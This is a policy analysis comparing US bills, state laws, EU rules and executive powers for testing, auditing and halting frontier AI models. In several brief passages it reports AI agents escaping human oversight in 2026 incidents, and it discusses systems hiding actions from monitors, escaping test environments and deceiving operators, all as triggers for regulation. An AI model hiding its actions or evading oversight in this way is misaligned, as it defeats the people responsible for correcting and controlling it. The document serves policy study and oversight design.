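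The office might well have no staff. A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes this complaint, and the bill's text supports it. The Under Secretary's position appears in a definition. The bill authorises no money for the office, and the fees it lets the Under Secretary charge may cover only the cost of registering developers.

The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting, framework or assessment duties, and would count every day as a new violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, about a fifth of the annual revenue of a developer that only just qualified as very large, but a much smaller share for the biggest companies. Mowshowitz, writing about OpenAI's blueprint before this bill existed, thought that fines in the millions were useless at this scale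 and that the government must be able to force compliance. The bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

Mowshowitz also feared that a federal law might displace state laws and then go unenforced. The bill reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and bring their own cases. But if the US Attorney General then sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and leave it pending.

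### Licensed private auditors

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has kept the promises in its framework, while the verification organization doing the licensed assessment judges whether those promises, and the way the developer carries them out, are good enough.

The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the findings privately first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Officials who think a redaction goes too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it. Khan had criticised OpenAI's blueprint for not naming anyone to settle such disputes.

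The bill itself sets no fine for a developer that rejects the advice. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the Under Secretary might be able to require some fixes, but the text leaves this unclear.

The verifier's standard is odder than the procedure. Under it, mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to add $50 billion to the economy and sees a one-in-ten chance that it will contribute to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model easily passes. Few people would accept those odds from a chemical plant. A private firm would also make this judgment, and a general-purpose model's benefits are so broad that the firm could defend almost any estimate of them.

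Supporters value the flexibility that critics call vagueness. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a fellow, backs the bill because it licenses specialists instead of fixing technical standards in law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, the licensing office can revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

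By contrast, the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier whose carelessness contributed to a $2 billion cyberattack that injured nobody would owe no damages.

The market would also have very few customers, so a verifier with two clients might lose half its income by offending one. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report on their independence every year. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Khan had raised the same problem with OpenAI's auditors and pointed to rotation and independent selection as the usual remedies, neither of which the bill requires.

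Khan questions whether a private market is needed. The federal government uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. She counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly. Her argument is persuasive about the volume of work and conflicts of interest, but direct government assessment brings back the capacity problem she identified in OpenAI's plan, while private verifiers can at least offer industry salaries.

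### What government testing the bill requires

The FRONTIER Act does not require government testing of models before or after release. Developers would not have to give CAISI access, and the bill does not mention CAISI.

Three provisions come close to guaranteeing that someone in government runs the model, but none does. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses a third party to assess dangerous capabilities, and the third party would normally be private. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, for example to reproduce an earlier finding, but a licensed verifier would carry it out. Before issuing a final order that a company suspend a model, the Commerce Secretary must prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods that apply.

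This bill includes a power to suspend models, so it isn't a pure example of testing without a veto. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, against developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A company could demand a hearing within the department, but it could not go to court until the order became final, except to bring constitutional claims.

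The bill also defines "imminent" broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Read literally, a present risk qualifies even if the disaster is years away. A determined Secretary could use that wording against many models.

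In exchange, developers would get the rule missing from OpenAI's blueprint, which would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. If the rule had been law in June 2026, officials worried about a catastrophe from GPT-5.6 would have had to issue an order with stated reasons and an expiry date. The rule would not have helped if they had cited a lesser danger, or if OpenAI had preferred not to sue.

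### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in early June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office covers fraud, schools, layoffs and liquid cooling as well as frontier models. The July bill kept only the frontier provisions and changed most of them.

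The June draft would have written CAISI into law and put it in charge of licensing verifiers. CAISI would also have evaluated AI systems, though the summary lists no requirement that developers submit them. The July bill gave the licensing to the new Under Secretary instead. By then Obernolte had put CAISI into a separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

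The June draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have a licensed verifier. The July bill requires verifiers only for the very large tier, but its lower revenue threshold covers well-funded laboratories with few customers, which the draft would have missed. The bill also adds the emergency orders and drops the draft's whistleblower protections, which included double back pay for employees who suffer retaliation.

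The sponsors also rewrote the clause on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The draft would have blocked any state law aimed specifically at AI model development, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July version would block only state laws on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and it has no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

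It's unclear which existing state laws the bill would override. The bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that a law already on its books isn't new. But the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they are targeting.

If the sponsors are right, the timing is a problem. If the President signed the same text on 1 March 2027, preemption would begin that day. The three sets of rules would be due on 28 August 2027, and the first federal frameworks and audits on 1 March 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier on 28 August 2027, very large developers would have a year to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until February 2029. Khan warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's plan, where Congress preempts state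 law before the federal replacement works. Delaying preemption until the federal duties began would close most of the gap.

None of this is about to happen. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). H.R. 9925 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

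### State laws

The states have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also creates a channel for reporting incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty that the state's attorney general can enforce (Governor Newsom's office, 2025). It does not require an outside audit. The whistleblower protection would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the bill does not preempt state law on that subject.

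New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and a first violation could cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These laws show that companies can accept having to publish frameworks, but there is no evidence yet about compulsory audits because no company has had to undergo one.

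California has also begun to build a supply of auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how verification organizations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 813 calls the verifiers "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Fathom sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. Sen. McNerney's office says the scheme is voluntary, so it may avoid federal preemption. It could also give a federal licensing office some experienced applicants.

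### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines a duty to test with a power to intervene afterwards. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The European Commission can also designate less heavily trained models, which the Under Secretary could not do. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model itself, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks it finds. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release.

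Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the office can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigations or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply from August 2026.

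A developer that refuses access or ignores a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaching the reporting, framework or assessment duties for a year could cost about a quarter of that amount, but defying an emergency order for a year could cost $3.65 billion.

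Europe's version has an advantage over both American proposals because the government may run the model itself and act on what it finds. It also avoids OpenAI's deadline problem, since the Commission's right to test doesn't expire when the model goes on sale. But a recall works only while the developer controls the model. If the developer has published the weights, a recall can't remove the copies people have downloaded, so only testing before release is useful.

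## The case for making release depend on testing

A test does little to protect the public if the developer can still release a model that fails it. Suppose CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the law required only testing and publication, the developer could publish the finding with a rebuttal and start selling the model the same day. People who want release to depend on testing think a bad result should keep the developer from releasing the model.

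The case for making release depend on testing is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone with a copy can run it privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't recall those copies. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it, but the model could be misused before then, since Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in only one night.

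A legal rule would also restrain a cautious developer's competitors, which the developer can't do alone. A release rule would have bound both Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI, which had a comparable model within about a month.

Support for such a rule has grown since the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents escaped human oversight. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) joined groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in asking for binding government standards and for independent evaluators to examine models before deployment, including deployment inside the company. Microsoft already gives CAISI access by agreement, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

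### Three strengths of rule

A test-first rule forbids release until someone has tested the model. A pass-first rule forbids release until the model has met a standard. A halt power lets officials restrict or withdraw a model after its release.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and testers report in April that it gives novices serious help with a pathogen. Under a test-first rule, the developer could still release the model in April. Under a pass-first rule, the developer would have to fix the problem and show that the fix worked before release. If officials had only a halt power, the model could have been on sale since March, and they would be deciding whether to withdraw it.

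A test-first rule would close the gap in OpenAI's blueprint, under which a developer could release a model that CAISI had run out of time to evaluate. Combined with a halt power, it comes close to a pass-first rule, because officials would know the results on release day and could act at once. But if officials did nothing, a pass-first rule would block the release, while the combination would allow it. An overworked agency would therefore cause too many delays under a pass-first rule and too many dangerous releases under the combination.

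There is a good argument for requiring a model to pass its tests before the developer publishes its weights, because a halt power can't stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. For models that stay on the developer's servers, the government could rely on testing and a halt power without requiring a pass. This argument is weaker if thieves can steal the weights from those servers, so those models would also need strong security rules.

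### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The bill covers AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution were enacted into law.

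The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Its testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated attacker. Much of the work would be classified. Each participating developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary requested, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and details of how they built it. CAISI can learn a good deal by prompting a model through an ordinary interface, but this bill could put a copy of the model, a company's most valuable asset, on a government computer.

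A developer that failed to meet these duties could not deploy a covered system. Violating the duties or the deployment ban would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market. That is clearly the aim, but the text sets no pass mark, so a model that did terribly could still be released. Nor does it say that the tests must be finished. A developer must "participate" and supply what the Secretary asks for, and it could argue that it had done both on the day it delivered the weights. If a court agreed, the rule would delay almost nobody. The Secretary could reply that participation lasts until the testers are done. If a court preferred that reading, testing could hold up a release indefinitely,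 because the bill gives the testers no deadline.

The start date is also a problem. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, developers would have to participate in the programme from that day, but it wouldn't have to exist until 30 May. Read literally, the bill would stop developers from deploying any new covered system between those dates.

The programme would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers threats to critical infrastructure and weaponization by an adversary, but also significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". The bill's definition of loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which ordinary chatbots often do. These broad definitions do limited harm while the bill only gathers evidence. They would be dangerous in a rule that required models to pass tests before release, because an official could find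 grounds to fail any model.

The bill's stated purpose is to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to give Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, drawing on the test results and recommending standards, certification and licensing requirements. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks and might escape their control.

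Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, which makes the 90-day deadline seem unrealistic. The blog also predicted that the programme would turn into active regulation, since companies would face penalties for withholding information. It probably would, because the department has to recommend licensing rules. But Congress would have to vote on those rules, and by then it would have a year of test results to consider.

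### Blocking a model that fails

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026), he wants the government to stop dangerous models the way it stops unsafe aircraft from taking off. Anthropic published a framework for legislation the same day. Khan contrasts it with OpenAI's blueprint of eight days earlier, because Anthropic would let the government block or reverse a deployment if the model failed.

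Third parties would run the tests, and the government would decide how to respond to the results. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* quotes Amodei's view that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks. Quartz (2026) lists the four risks that would qualify: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that accelerates AI development. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Amodei would limit the blocking power to these risks and add safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

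The aviation comparison supports making release depend on testing, but it offers less help with the details. Aircraft regulators can check a wing against a published strength requirement and learn from decades of crash investigations. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how much help with a pathogen is too much. Until someone sets one, the official in charge will decide what counts as "unacceptable" by personal judgment.

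Two days after Amodei published the essay, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government had used much the same power he had asked for, but without the legal limits. The episode suggests that officials will sometimes block models whether or not Congress gives them a procedure for doing so, which strengthens the case for Congress to write one.

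On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published the clearest proposal for requiring models to pass safety tests before release. Her framework would have NIST write measurable safety standards and bar developers from releasing covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met those standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, including agents that escape from secure test environments. NIST would also develop specialised standards for open-source models.

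Cantwell has not yet turned the framework into a bill. A committee aide cited in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said that penalties could be civil or criminal and that negotiations would settle the enforcement mechanism. The aide thought national security experts might test for weapons risks, while outside firms might have the expertise to test whether agents deceive their operators. The framework is a large shift for Cantwell, who had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards earlier in the year. Roll Call noted that it could set the tone if Democrats won the Senate, which they did in November, and she returned to the committee chair.

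Giving the decisive judgment to an auditor makes it harder for a politician to favour a friendly company. But the auditor will face enormous pressure to approve the release of products worth billions of dollars, so its independence matters much more than it does under the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers only recommend fixes.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a set of hazard levels for AI instead of a single pass mark. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would set the levels, modelling them on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check them. A developer might be allowed to offer a model with strong biology skills to verified scientists but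 not to everyone, just as a laboratory may work with a lethal virus if it has the right equipment. Setting levels seems more sensible than asking whether a general-purpose model is "safe", but the agencies would have only six months to agree on where each level begins.

Some senators were negotiating over a federal power to block models before Cantwell published her framework. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that included this power, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overrode state AI laws. ARI's coalition wrote to the Senate two days later and urged Congress not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. The exchange might be worth considering if the federal government could actually block a dangerous model, but if it never used the power, Californians would have lost a working law and gained nothing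 in return.

### Stopping a model after release

The AI Kill Switch Act relies on action after release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes it as a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

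The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so officials could not act on an alarming test result alone. A covered incident can be unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It can also be a system hiding one of its actions from a monitor, even if nobody is hurt. The bill therefore gives officials substantial power over a model that misbehaves without causing harm, but little power to prevent a misuse disaster they foresee.

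It would apply to companies that offer a model as a hosted service, had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down. When writing the rules, officials would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. These options matter because a hospital or a power company may depend on the model by the time something goes wrong.

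An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the figure in the FRONTIER Act. Unlike an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, an order under this bill would have no expiry date.

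A House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials act earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would provide "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so officials could order a correction before anyone was hurt. The outline also includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and it would let states adopt stronger rules. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, and the act's effect will depend largely on how they define danger.

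Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both this kind of federal proposal and similar recommendations that California published the same week. It argues that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without anyone knowing what evidence would justify it or whether the procedure works. The Kill Switch Act does list the incidents that would justify a shutdown, though the list is strange. It is weak on whether the procedure works, because CISA would have to verify that a company had carried out an order but the text does not require a drill beforehand. Without a drill, a company could discover during an emergency that its shutdown system also turned off the tools it needed to investigate.

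### Delay and competition

The most obvious objection to making release depend on testing is the delay. If four developers submitted models in the same week and CAISI could evaluate only two in 30 days, a rule requiring a test before release would make the last two developers wait about 60 days. If the rule also required models to pass, a second test for a model that failed could add another month.

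Defenders would also lose time, because a model that finds software flaws is useful for fixing them. S. 2938 defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". If a court counted access over the internet, the bar on deployment would cover an early release to software maintainers like the one Anthropic arranged for Mythos Preview. A better rule would exempt small, supervised releases to people who need to prepare.

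Supporters usually answer with a time limit on the government's review. But if the developer must keep waiting after the limit expires, an official can block a model by never making a decision. Here too, a reasonable compromise would be to allow officials one extension, with written reasons. After that, the developer could release a hosted model, which officials could still halt, but would have to wait for a decision before publishing weights.

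A release rule might also protect large firms from smaller rivals, because large firms can spread the cost of lawyers, secure facilities and repeated tests over far more revenue. Anthropic's proposal tries to avoid this by covering only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations in training and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. S. 2938 has no such exemption, and its minimum fine would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Each day's fine would exceed a week's revenue for a developer that takes in $50 million a year, while a company that takes in $50 billion a year would cover the fine with less than 11 minutes of revenue.

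The exemptions don't remove all suspicion that the rule would protect established companies. Tech Newsday noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to offer shares to the public later in the year, and investors might like a rule that made it harder for new companies to compete. A newcomer could spend $1 billion on research long before it had much to sell, then face the same wait as Anthropic with none of Anthropic's income. That is a real disadvantage, but an inexperienced developer with a very powerful model is a poor candidate for exemption.

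Foreign models are a harder problem. A Chinese developer can publish weights online without US approval, and Americans can download them. As written, S. 2938 would apply to anyone who deploys a covered system in American commerce and to any company that substantially modifies one. The government might therefore be able to enforce it against an American business that built a product on a Chinese model, but it could do little about a criminal who ran the original model on their own computer.

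The value of blocking an American model therefore depends on how far behind the foreign ones are. If a foreign developer will publish an equally dangerous model in six months, a block provides at most six months of protection. That could be long enough to patch software or improve the screening of DNA orders, if the government uses the time. A block with no end date would eventually hurt American companies without protecting anyone. This is the best reason to make blocks temporary and to pursue the common international standards that both Cantwell and Microsoft want.

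### Political abuse

Loesel warns that officials will misuse a checkpoint. The warning applies most strongly to a rule that models must pass tests before release, because a company waiting for permission has the most to lose by refusing officials a favour. A veto before release would also raise constitutional questions about free speech.

Amodei's list of four risks would make it harder to block a model for its politics, since an official would have to invent a cyber or biological danger. Written test standards would make that harder still. If NIST had published a threshold and two testers had found the model below it, a refusal to allow its release would look very suspicious. Classified tests, such as those in S. 2938, would weaken this protection unless a judge could see the results.

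The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to send Congress a report after each order, naming the company, the action and the finding behind it. This safeguard would take almost no work. The officials who restricted GPT-5.6 in June did not have to write such a report. The requirement might not have changed what they did, but members of the other party would have known what to ask about.

Court review is slow. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey a block while its case was pending. A month off the market could cost it more than the case was worth, so it might well give the official what he wanted instead of suing. Congress could reduce this pressure by making every block lapse after a few weeks unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it.

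## What the President can require under existing law

The Commerce Department used existing export controls to act against Anthropic in June 2026. Congress designed those controls mainly to keep weapons, machines and technical secrets away from foreign rivals. Several other existing laws could also affect a frontier developer. A testing programme needs some mixture of information, access to the model, new tests and a way to stop a release. Congress wrote these other laws for different purposes, so each provides only part of what the programme needs.

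*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses these laws in order of their likely usefulness. It places the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising, but concludes that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for both missile production and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Act is best known for letting the government require companies to fill its orders first, but section 705, which lets the government collect information, is more useful for AI.

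Under section 705, the President can require a company to keep records and submit reports. He can have officials inspect its books, premises or property and take sworn testimony from its staff. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

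The President can use this power only to administer or enforce the Act. Since 2003 this has explicitly included studying whether American industry can support the national defence. Before sending a demand, officials must define its scope and purpose and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. That last condition could make it harder for a President to demand test results that CAISI has already collected under a voluntary agreement.

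### Executive Order 14110

President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act when he signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that developers of especially large models would have to disclose their training activities, cybersecurity, and safety-test results.

The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. A fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed some of the models that worried biologists most.

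In September 2024 the Commerce Department tried to turn the order into a regular survey, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau runs the department's export controls and its surveys of defence industries. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. They would have had to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second whose machines were linked at 300 gigabits a second or faster.

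A cluster that just met this threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at its theoretical top speed, though real training runs are slower. A company that declared a planned cluster would therefore often have warned officials about a very large model months before it existed.

After each notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) reported that the answers would cover development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, so a Chinese laboratory with no American operations would not have had to report.

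The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect the reports but could not change section 705, which is a statute. Trump or a successor could restore the reporting duty with a new order while the Act remains in force.

### Why a reporting duty may not produce a test

Section 705 covers information, reports, records, inspection and testimony, but it does not mention making a company run an experiment to produce new information. If Commerce asks a developer how much its new model helps novices make pathogens, and the developer has never tested this, the developer can truthfully answer that it has no results.

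A government lawyer could reply that a report often takes new work. A manufacturer asked how many shells it could produce in a year has to work out the answer, and running a standard set of questions through a model is arguably no different. The lawyer could also cite the power to inspect property. A model's weights are company property, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model can do, so using the model may be the only meaningful way to inspect it.

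The inspection argument is the better of the two because the company would only have to give the government access, and the government would do the testing. But an inspection must still fit the purpose of the Act. A study of whether AI companies could supply the armed forces does. A check on whether a chatbot would help a terrorist is closer to product safety, and a judge might doubt that Congress meant a law about industrial supply to authorise safety inspections. Commerce tried to avoid this problem in 2024 by presenting its rule as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. That description works well for hacking, since the armed forces could use the same skill, but less well for a model that hides its actions from its operator.

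Title I of the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', so an official might be able to place a compulsory order for access to an unreleased model and then test it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains why this would be difficult. Under the present Act, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that he can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A few weeks' use of a model hardly fits that description. A House bill to renew the Act, H.R. 7688, would also limit the power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

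Even on the broadest reading, section 705 does not let officials delay a release, so a company could answer every question and launch the model the same day.

### The Act expires on 11 December

The Defense Production Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that don't expire, and section 705 isn't one of them.

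Congress has let the Act lapse before, in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026. It then moved the date to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). That law took effect on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

Federal funding runs out on the same day. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on 30 November that Congress had not agreed on what would follow. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee that handles spending, expected another temporary funding law lasting until February or March. That law would renew the Defense Production Act only if its drafters added a clause for it, which they could easily do, as they did in September. H.R. 7688 would renew the Act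 until September 2031. The bill cleared its House committee 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

A lapse might not immediately end the President's power to demand information. Section 705 grants it while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, which would be until December 2028. A company would answer that Congress listed the provisions that survive and left this one out. It could also argue that a demand cannot be necessary to administer an Act that no longer operates. Demands that officials make before the Act lapses look safer, because section 706 lets the government sue over obligations that arose while the Act was in force.

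### The export-control directive to Anthropic

Export controls, unlike section 705, offer a way to stop a company from providing a model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technology need an export licence. Most licence requirements depend on a public list of items. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a separate set of "catch-all" controls, dating from the early 1990s, on widely available items that somebody might put to a dangerous use.

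The bureau can impose such a control quickly by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. It doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, usually about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

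At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

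The global shutdown therefore resulted partly from how Anthropic kept its customer records. The restriction did not cover American citizens or permanent residents, so a developer that had checked customers' citizenship or residency documents at sign-up could have kept serving most Americans. Other developers now have a good reason to start checking. If they do, a similar letter will do much less to keep a dangerous model from criminals in the United States.

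Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal citations odd. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from a limited group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it covered every foreign country, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. The letter also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits better, but it doesn't settle whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

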